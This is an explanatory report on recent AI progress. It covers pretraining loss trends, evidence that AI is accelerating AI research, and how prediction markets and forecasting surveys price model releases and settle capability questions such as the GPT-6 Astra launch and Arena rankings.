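Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50% adds −ln(0.5), or 0.69, to the total, while 60% adds only 0.51. The tester repeats this for every token in the text and takes the average. A lower average means better predictions. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

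In METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward. Based on the fitted lines, the loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous three years.

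Optimists see OpenAI's models as a good example of why progress need not stop when one training method stalls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This partly supports the sceptics, but the models still became far more capable over those years because OpenAI improved its later training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

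The steep drop since February is harder to interpret. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computing power would give a gradual slowdown, so something else must have changed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

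The measurement could also be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test text was small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a bend in 2026, though it might have made the earlier line look flatter than it was.

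Even a real sevenfold acceleration in loss would not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Epoch's capabilities index and a similar index that METR uses do not show the same acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a long task depends on what the model can do with thousands of them.

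Loss has an advantage over most benchmarks because it does not saturate in the same way and nobody chose it to flatter recent models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing his company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Together, the two records make it hard to argue that pretraining has stopped working, but it is much less clear how long OpenAI's recent pace can last.

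### Could the inputs run short?

Exponential growth in results has so far required exponential growth in inputs, above all computing power. Even committed optimists expect growth in some of these inputs to slow. AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that training compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in the coming years. The group also estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it was very uncertain about this.

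Reinforcement learning may also have had a one-time advantage. Suppose a company first uses 1% as much computing power for it as for pretraining, and two years later uses equal amounts for both. Computing power for reinforcement learning has then increased a hundredfold on top of any growth in pretraining. The company cannot repeat this, because after that it can only increase reinforcement learning about as fast as its total computing power grows. Progress would look unusually fast during those two years, then return to roughly its earlier rate from a higher level.

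Optimists mainly reply that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Kaplan writes that such algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate, so those much stronger models used at most about five times as much. An outside paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $36 million to train this year could be matched for $1 million in two years.

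Other evidence suggests a slower rate, at least for part of the process. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them all on the same fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

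This is far below sixfold, but Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and everything that companies keep secret. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and some methods may only help at a larger scale. The true rate at the frontier could be well above their estimate and still be below Ho and colleagues' figure.

Their result also weakens Sutskever's argument that developers have only one internet to train on. Most of the gain came from data, and the newer collections were better partly because researchers had improved how they extracted and filtered the text. Developers can therefore keep getting better models from a fixed supply of text for some time, though presumably not forever.

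Progress still depends on computing power. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Better algorithms make a shortage of chips or electricity less damaging to the trend, but a long shortage would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms too.

### AI that speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* is the best-known account of how progress could become much faster than any past trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and other forecasters. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building models that are good at AI research. As OpenBrain automates more of its research, it makes faster progress and sooner builds models that can automate even more.

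In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Early in 2027 OpenBrain has a model that programs better than any human and runs 200,000 copies of it at once. The copies speed up algorithmic progress only about fourfold, because they have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. A later model is better than people at choosing which experiments to run, and by September progress is about 50 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking.

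The argument depends on whether each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. A modest difference in this assumption can change the forecast from accelerating progress to a slowdown. Suppose the first step of progress takes four months. If faster research makes every further step take a fifth less time than the last, the steps take 4, 3.2 and 2.56 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into 20 months, until some physical limit intervened. If every step instead takes a fifth longer than the last because the easy ideas are gone, ten steps take more than eight years.

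Time horizons could grow faster than exponentially even if the explosion has not begun. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra argues that long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. A team can easily divide up a month of software work, though not the fixing of one small bug. An AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them up, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without any change in the pace of research. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

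More direct evidence came in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic based on staff interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's contribution to the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

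Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's study, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in 2026 and otherwise unchanged progress. The steeper trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models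 are included.

Even if the pace of progress did double, it might have done so only once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer compares different companies' models on Epoch's index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company's progress was roughly steady before and after its jump. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to help much, so nobody credited them with OpenAI's jump. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the large increase in reinforcement learning came well after that.

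Some of the speed-up may also come from money. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI. If AI increases it tenfold and nothing else changes, progress is only about 3.5 times as fast, because the extra workers have to share the same chips. That gives a company a strong reason to buy more chips. Once Tadepalli counts the likely increase in chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls from the 80% in METR's report to less than half. Optimists could reply that Anthropic wants the extra chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, so the purchase is part of the loop. But if the loop needs ever more hardware, factories and power stations limit its speed.

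Reports from AI companies' own staff are weaker evidence than they seem. AI Futures cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, and notes that research as a whole must have sped up much less. People also misjudge such effects. In METR's randomized trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, but believed it had made them faster. Today's tools are far better, but agents made clumsy choices in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that people still supply much of the judgement.

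The case for continued fast progress does not depend on the feedback loop. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, the horizon would more than triple in a year. Forecasts like *AI 2027* do depend on the loop, and the evidence for them is suggestive but thin. The next year should help settle whether AI is driving the acceleration in Anthropic's models. If it is, they should improve faster still in 2027, and by more than the growth in Anthropic's computing power can explain. If Anthropic merely adopted a better training method late, they should keep improving at about their present rate.

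## How does a prediction market price the release of a new model?

A release contract is a bet on whether a company will make a certain model available by a certain time. A trader can bet on when OpenAI will release its next model without any opinion on whether pretraining has stalled or AI is speeding up its own research. Anyone can use a set of these contracts to estimate how likely traders think a release is in a given month, though the estimate is only as good as the rules on what counts as a release.

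### The usual contracts

The simplest contract has a single deadline. In late March 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by 30 April at 58% and GPT-6 by 30 June at 21%, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The GPT-6 price covers the whole three months to its deadline, so it doesn't show when in that period traders expected the model, or how much later they expected it if it missed the deadline.

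Exchanges usually offer a separate contract for each of several deadlines for the same model, and one release can make several of them pay out. If a model comes out in August, everyone who holds "Yes" on release before 1 September, 1 October or 1 November wins. The prices should rise with the date, and they need not add up to a dollar.

Other contracts are about the exact day. In December 2025 Polymarket listed 24 possible outcomes for the release of OpenAI's next frontier model, one for each day from 8 to 30 December and one for 31 December or later. Only one could win, so in principle their prices add up to $1. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?* puts the total volume at $10.1 million, of which $9.2 million was on 11 December. The next most popular date, 12 December, had $215,000. Volume counts every trade up to settlement,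 including any made after the announcement, so these totals alone can't show how much of the money was traded before it.

Traders also bet on which of two events will come first. In March they gave GPT-6 a 58.5% chance of coming out before the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. PredictMarketCap counted $611,000 in volume on this question, about eight times as much as on whether GPT-6 would come out by 30 June. The price is hard to use as an AI forecast because it also rises when traders expect the game to be delayed.

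### Reading a ladder

In early June 2026 Kalshi's ladder for GPT-6 had the prices in the second column below. The other columns follow from them.

| Deadline | Price of "Yes" | Period since the last deadline | Chance of release in that period | Chance if there is no earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July | 3 cents | June | 3% | 3% |
| Before 1 August | 17 cents | July | 14% | 14% |
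| Before 1 October | 55 cents | August and September | 38% | 46% |
| Before 1 November | 66 cents | October | 11% | 24% |

The fourth column is the difference between neighbouring prices, which a trader could buy by combining two bets. "Yes" on a release before 1 October cost 55 cents and "No" on a release before 1 August cost about 83 cents, or $1.38 for the pair. If OpenAI released GPT-6 in August or September, the pair would pay $2. Otherwise it would pay $1. The trader was sure to get $1 back, so the remaining 38 cents bought a bet that paid $1 if the release came in those two months.

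The last column shows the chance of a release in each period for someone who has reached the start of it and is still waiting:

P(release in the period, given none earlier) = (later price − earlier price) / (100 − earlier price)

If the model has not been released by 1 August, the chance of a release in August or September is (55 − 17)/(100 − 17), or about 46%, because 38 of the remaining 83 percentage points fall in those two months. If it has not been released by 1 October, the chance of a release that month is (66 − 55)/(100 − 55), or 11/45, which is about 24%.

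The prices imply that the monthly chance of a release rose steeply until August and then stayed at about one in four. The 46% figure covers both August and September, which works out to about 26% for each month, so the drop to 24% in October does not mean that traders expected OpenAI to lose momentum. The prices also imply a 34% chance of no release before November.

The ladder also gives a rough median release date. If the chance of a release by a given date rises evenly between 1 August and 1 October, it passes 50% around 23 September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 on 3 September, about three weeks earlier and within the period traders had thought most likely.

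This arithmetic magnifies small errors in the prices. If both prices were off by two cents in opposite directions, the 46% for August and September could be anything from 42% to 49%. The 24% for October could be anything from 16% to 32%, because it comes from a difference of only 11 cents.

Prices on a ladder can even be out of order. In *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, an analysis for a betting site, Hari (2026) points out that on 2 September Kalshi's cheapest offer of "Yes" was 94 cents for a GPT-6 release before November and 93 cents for one before 2027. The later deadline can't be less likely, since it includes the earlier one. But nobody could make a certain profit from the mistake, because buying "Yes" on before 2027 at 93 cents and "No" on before November at 8 cents would have cost $1.01 to guarantee a payment of $1. Inconsistencies of a cent or two can therefore last, especially on contracts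 that few people trade.

### What counts as a release

Most of the rules deal with access. Polymarket's contract for December 2025 accepted an open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join, but not "a closed beta or any form of private access". The access rule can change the outcome when a company releases a model in stages. According to Hari, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and made it generally available on 9 July. A contract with a deadline of 30 June might pay out if its rules accept a limited preview, but not if they require public access.

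The December contract also had to define a frontier model, since OpenAI often releases smaller and more specialized ones. It excluded models built for one kind of task, such as GPT-5.1-Codex for programming, and cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 mini. A flagship model outside the GPT series would have counted. The test was whether OpenAI described the model as one of its "most capable or next-generation, general-purpose flagship models", so the wording of a press release could decide who won.

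Kalshi and Polymarket had different rules for what counted as GPT-6, and the difference became important. Kalshi required "a model called GPT-6 or greater". Polymarket also accepted a model that people recognized as the successor to GPT-5, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3, according to the rules in Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*. If OpenAI had called its next big model only "Astra", Kalshi's contract would not have paid, but Polymarket's traders could have argued about whether theirs should.

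Traders can also disagree about a model's release date. Manifold's *June 2026 AI model releases* (2026) let people bet play money on which models would come out that month. The market's creator counted MiniMax M3 as a June release but not Alibaba's Qwen 3.7, because the blog post announcing Qwen was dated 31 May. A trader objected that Qwen had come out 16 hours after M3 and that the May date was due to time zones. The trader also complained that the creator was betting in the same market. Qwen eventually settled as Yes. Polymarket reduces the time-zone problem by setting its deadlines in US Eastern Time.

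The same Manifold market included the answer "Claude Mythos (or any variant)". When Anthropic's Claude Fable came out, the market's creator counted it because it seemed to belong to the same class. Someone who had bet against a model named Mythos could reasonably have felt cheated, although the rules allowed for Mythos-level models under other names.

### What moves the price

Company statements are the most useful clues, and OpenAI made several about Astra. On 31 July The Information reported that Sam Altman had shown the model to policymakers in Washington. On 1 August OpenAI publicly disclosed it as its next major model, and Polymarket opened a contract on its release within hours. A week later the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused some training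 for two weeks after a security incident.

Around the middle of the month, Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) priced release by 31 August at 13%, by 15 September at 40%, by 30 September at 78% and by 31 October at 89%. These prices implied a 27% chance of release in the first half of September and a 38% chance in the second half. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level, that it had suitable safeguards and that it planned to release the model "soon". This statement made traders expect an earlier release. On Kalshi, the best bid for release before 18 September rose from 73 cents the night before the statement to 93 cents two mornings later.

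Traders also look for signs that a company is testing a new model. In late August a website that tracks such tests reported a new OpenAI model labelled "mozaik-alpha-fdm", and people on X speculated about a launch in the first week of September. In June a Manifold trader bought "Yes" on Mythos after hearing that users had seen "Mythos 5" on Anthropic's website. Another replied that the name had been there "for a second" before it disappeared. The Mythos answer later settled as Yes, but the sighting alone would not have settled a real-money contract. Polymarket's rules for GPT-5.6, which appear in Polymarket Explorer's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?*, exclude labelling errors and placeholder text unless the public can use the model. One Manifold trader relied on a much weaker clue, betting on a new release because Claude seemed to be "getting dumber".

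A release can make traders expect the next one later. Two days after GPT-5.5 came out in April, the price of a contract on GPT-6 being released by 30 September was 57 cents, down 14.5 cents in a day, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*. The price probably fell because OpenAI had just numbered its new flagship as part of the GPT-5 series. But people traded only $141 worth of the contract that day, so one or two of them may have caused the whole fall.

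Rivals' launches matter because companies respond to them. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and within two weeks the press reported that Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Traders who read those reports had good reason to expect a new OpenAI model in December. Conversely, in March 2026, when the market price implied a 3.6% chance that Claude 5 would be released by the end of the month, PredictMarketCap suggested that Anthropic might feel little pressure to hurry while Claude was ahead of its competitors. This is a plausible guess, but a low price doesn't show why traders think a release is unlikely.

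Not every price or sudden jump is worth explaining. On 15 August Polymarket showed a 21% chance that GPT-6 would be released by 15 September, but the best bid and the best offer were 20 cents apart, and people had traded just $10.64 of the contract since it opened. In March PredictMarketCap reported that a contract on DeepSeek V4 had risen 36 points in a day and took this as a sign that traders knew something before the press did. But it also listed the price as 4.9%, which is too low for a contract that had just risen 36 points.

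### Following GPT-6 to its launch

The contract on GPT-6 by the end of September has the most complete record. Polymarket's "by 30 September" and Kalshi's "before 1 October" have the same deadline, but their rules on the model's name differ. The mid-August price comes from Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* and the later prices come from Hari, with times in US Eastern Time.

| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Price of "Yes" |
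|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Polymarket | 57 cents |
| Early June | Kalshi | 55 cents |
| Mid-August | Polymarket | 43 cents |
| 30 August | Kalshi | about 46 cents |
| 2 September, 4 a.m. | Kalshi | 61 cents |
| 2 September, 11 a.m. | Kalshi | 19 cents |
| 2 September, 12:30 p.m. | Kalshi | 84 cents |
| 2 September, 3 p.m. | Kalshi | 88 cents |

Traders probably became more optimistic about GPT-6 between June and the end of August, even though the price fell by about nine cents. A contract with a deadline loses value as time passes without a release. The June ladder implied that if GPT-6 was still unreleased at the start of September, the chance of a release that month would be only about 26%. The actual price was around 46 cents, and the news about Astra is the obvious explanation for the difference.

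The swings on 2 September were mainly about whether OpenAI would call Astra GPT-6, not when it would come out. Kalshi's contracts on Astra stayed at 93 cents or more throughout that morning, so traders were confident that the model would be released within weeks. In July The Information had reported that the company had not decided between GPT-6 and a name in the GPT-5 series, such as GPT-5.7. Neither swing reflected any news about what the model could do, and Hari found no statement from OpenAI that day that could explain either the fall to 19 cents or the recovery at lunchtime. Some buyers may have had inside information, but it's impossible to tell from the prices.

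### Working out the odds on a name

Kalshi's contract on Astra paid if OpenAI released that model "regardless of the commercial name". A model called "GPT-6 Astra" would make both contracts pay, while one called "Astra" or "GPT-5.7" would make only the Astra contract pay. At 3 p.m. on 2 September, the midpoint price was 98.5 cents for Astra before October and 88 cents for GPT-6 before October. Hari divides one by the other:

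88 / 98.5 ≈ 89%

This is the implied chance that Astra would be called GPT-6 if OpenAI released it before October. Using bids and offers instead of midpoints gives a range of 88% to 91%.

The division is valid only if one event includes the other. The chance of the name, given a release, is

P(OpenAI releases Astra as GPT-6) / P(OpenAI releases Astra)

No contract covered the top line exactly. The GPT-6 contract can stand in for it only if OpenAI would not give that name to a different model. Suppose the 88% had been made up of a 70% chance that Astra would be released as GPT-6 and an 18% chance that another model would get the name. The chance that Astra, if released, would be called GPT-6 would then have been 70/98.5, or 71%, but dividing 88 by 98.5 would still have given 89%. With unrelated models, the result can even exceed 100%. The assumption was reasonable here because OpenAI was unlikely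 to have another model ready to release as GPT-6 within four weeks. The ladder calculation also works because one outcome includes the other, since every release before August is also a release before October.

The deadlines should match too. Kalshi's nearest deadlines were 16 September for GPT-6 and 18 September for Astra, and dividing those prices also gives 89%. But if GPT-6 Astra had come out on 16 or 17 September, only the Astra contract would have paid, so this second figure slightly understates the chance that Astra would be called GPT-6. Polymarket's deadlines did match, and its prices gave 90%, but that figure also includes the chance that a model with another name would count as GPT-5's successor.

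Hari compared the market with six language models. He gave them the rules and a dated list of the public evidence, but no prices, and asked how likely Astra was to be called GPT-6. Their estimates ranged from 33% to 44%, with a median of 39%. Their explanations cited five official posts in which OpenAI had written about Astra without using the name GPT-6, and the names of its latest flagships, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The gaps between earlier releases also suggested that it was too early for a new number. OpenAI had taken 16 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 33 months to get to GPT-4 and 29 to get to GPT-5, while September 2026 was only 13 months after GPT-5.

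The next day OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. The market had given this outcome about 2.3 times the probability that the language models had, which favours the market, but a single question is weak evidence. The result also depends on when the prices are taken. An hour and a half earlier, at 11 a.m. on 2 September, the same division would have given only about 20%, half the language models' estimate. That difference would need explaining if traders already knew the name.

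The staged launch tested the rules on access. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement on 3 September that the model was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations" and reports that it would reach paying users over the coming days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model that day, while the full headline of Schoon's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* (2026) adds "that you can't use just yet". Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that on 4 September OpenAI began giving the model to Business customers and to Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month.

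Kalshi's rules count an expensive subscription as public access, so by 4 September the model met the conditions for all of Kalshi's remaining GPT-6 deadlines, the first of which was 16 September. Someone who had bought the October contract for 19 cents two days earlier stood to collect a dollar. Polymarket also had a contract on whether Astra would be released by 3 September, which traded at 85.5% the day before that deadline. If the rules were the same as for Polymarket's other Astra contracts, access for a few selected organizations was not enough, so a trader who correctly predicted the model, its name and the launch day could still have had a weak claim to the money.

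## How are claims about capability turned into questions that can be settled?

A contract on a model's release can pay out even if the model is poor. To bet on how good a model is, two people who disagree need a test they will both accept, and words like "best" and "human-level" don't provide one. Question writers have used a website's ranking, benchmark scores, a company's risk rating of its own model, a vote that experts will hold years later, and judges chosen by the bettors. The resulting question is often narrower than the original disagreement.

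### Users' votes

Kalshi and Polymarket settle their "best AI model" contracts using Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes between answers from two unnamed models. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), a guide for people who bet on the ranking, reports that users had made over 5.3 million of these comparisons by April 2026.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with a method that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer is

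P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and Arena looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the formula puts A about 70 points ahead. If B also wins 60% against C, then A should be about 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time, even if no voter has ever compared the two.

A model can finish first by a margin that few users would notice. On 24 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points and another Google model, Argon, was second with 1,528, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). By the formula, voters should prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's 51.6% of the time. But if that ranking held until the deadline, a Kalshi contract on Carbon would pay a dollar and one on Argon would pay nothing.

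Both exchanges use the version of Arena's ranking with a setting called style control turned off. Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more bullet points and other formatting, even when the reasoning is no better, and style control corrects for this. With it off, a company can improve its chances of winning by changing how its model's answers look.

Markets also need a rule for ties. In August 2025 a tie on Kalshi settled as No, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025), so a trader could pick one of the two best models and still lose. Under the rules for December 2026, Kalshi gives the win to the tied model with the higher score, then to the one with more votes, then to the one released earlier. Several models can share first place on Kalshi because the column it uses allows for each rating's margin of error. Polymarket compares unrounded scores, and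 if two companies are still level, the first in alphabetical order wins, so Anthropic would beat Google.

Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December and Polymarket at noon. If a new model took the lead between the two checks, only Polymarket's result would change. The results differ more often because Kalshi's contracts name models, while Polymarket's name companies. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed finished first, so all its contracts settled as No. Traders had bought and sold $1.7 million of the July contracts. Polymarket's contracts paid out on Anthropic in July and September and on Google in October.

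### Who traders thought would be best

In November 2024 Kalshi opened a contract on the best model of 2025, and traders favoured OpenAI. They lost confidence in ChatGPT over the next year, according to Kubinec in *Prediction markets*. For two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI's Grok was the favourite at 35%. Google's Gemini then moved ahead. On 28 August traders gave Gemini a 58% chance, ChatGPT 19%, Grok 17% and Claude 2%. Google's price jumped to over 91% after it released Gemini 3 in November, and Google won.

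The table compares some of the prices with the results. All but the first row are from Polymarket.

| When traders set the price | Deadline | Favourite | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 (Kalshi) | End of 2025 | Google, 58% | Google |
| Mid-August 2025 | End of August 2025 | OpenAI, 73% | Google |
| December 2025 | End of March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | End of June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic |
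| Start of March 2026 | End of March 2026 | Anthropic, 54% | Anthropic |
| Mid-April 2026 | End of April 2026 | Anthropic, 93.5% | Anthropic |

Google won every monthly contract from August 2025 to January 2026, so its high prices in December were understandable. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, led the ranking by the next day, and won every month through September. Google won again in October, and on 24 November traders gave it a 97% chance of winning that month too.

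In December, prices gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. The version of Opus 4.6 that reasons before answering was in first place on both dates, so a single launch explains why both forecasts were wrong. If traders assumed that Google could not regain a lost lead, their prices imply that they saw a risk of losing it of about 10% a month until March and only about 4% a month after that. It is hard to see why the risk would fall, since a rival could release a better model in any month. Traders may instead have expected Google to regain a lost lead, though it did not do so until October.

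A company can win on Arena with an older model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and it went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from many tests. But the older Opus 4.6 still led Arena at the end of April, May and June. Users judging single answers may not notice improvements that matter in long programming tasks. They may also have liked the older model's style.

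Some traders have bet on the ratings themselves, which is closer to betting on the pace of progress. In April, when the leading model had 1,506 points, Kalshi's prices implied a 46% chance that some model would reach 1,550 before July. In late November the leader had 1,539. By Arena's formula, that 33-point difference means voters would prefer the November leader to the April leader about 55% of the time. The gain over seven months may look small because many everyday prompts leave hardly any room for a better answer.

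### Benchmark scores

A benchmark allows a more precise question, such as what the best score on a named test will be on 31 December. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, included several such questions in its forecasting survey for 2025. Epoch AI describes how the organizers settled these questions, and the final numbers were less straightforward than they look.

One question was about RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven open-ended problems in machine learning, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. The problems are measured in different ways, so METR converts each result to a common scale on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. An AI that beats the expert scores above 1. The benchmark score is the average over all seven problems.

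The organizers settled the question at 1.13, the result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was the best score anyone had measured. But that result covered only five of the seven problems. The highest possible score on a single problem ranges from 1.25 to 2.53, so leaving out two problems changes the highest possible average. It is 1.82 for all seven and could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 for five, depending on which two are missing. Epoch also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

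A published score can also change after it has been used to judge forecasts. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a computer, Epoch first reported a best result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6.

Forecasters must also predict what companies will disclose. Some respondents expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, because the scores might alarm regulators and the public. Someone with an accurate view of the models could therefore give a poor forecast by misjudging what the companies would report. Respondents also started from different facts, because the organizers updated the reference score for a benchmark of software repairs several weeks after the survey opened to include o3's much higher result. Some of the written explanations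 still relied on the old score.

Careful wording can make a bet harder to settle. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet that at most one of several milestones would happen before 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one milestone was a score above 80% on "all tasks" in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Requiring this score on every task prevents a high average from hiding a weak subject, but developers usually announce the average, so a model could meet the condition without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it.

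### A company's rating of its own model

AI Digest also wanted forecasts of dangerous abilities, which are harder to measure with a public test. For these it used the ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's 2023 plan for tracking severe risks from its models. OpenAI rated four kinds of risk, including persuasion, as low, medium, high or critical. AI Digest asked forecasters in its survey whether the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecast was 40%.

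In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. There was no longer a rating to check, whether or not models became much more persuasive that year, so the organizers left the question unsettled.

They could have settled it as No, since OpenAI never raised the rating to high. The 40% forecast would then have had a Brier score of 0.16. But this would have rewarded people for expecting weak models, even though the outcome was due to a change of policy. On the other hand, leaving the question out gave no credit to anyone who chose a low probability because they correctly expected OpenAI to drop the category. Companies may also be more likely to change a category when its rating becomes inconvenient, so the remaining questions could be an unrepresentative sample. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion for this reason.

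Even when a company keeps a risk category, it decides what the ratings mean. To give a model a high rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, OpenAI had to judge that the model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or that it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Reasonable people could disagree about how much help is meaningful. OpenAI had better access to its models than anyone else, but it also had a commercial interest in how they were rated.

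A question about a developer's rating of its own model works best when the rating has consequences. Traders who followed GPT-6 Astra had reason to care whether OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as critical, because the rating affected the release. They needed to predict the company's decision, and whether an independent expert would have agreed mattered less.

### A vote by experts in 2030

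Some claims are too broad for any single score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel LEAP, wrote scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops cancer cures on its own.

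There will be no statistic for which description fits best, so the institute asked its respondents to predict a vote. They estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Because the organizers can count those votes, they can reward people for accurate predictions.

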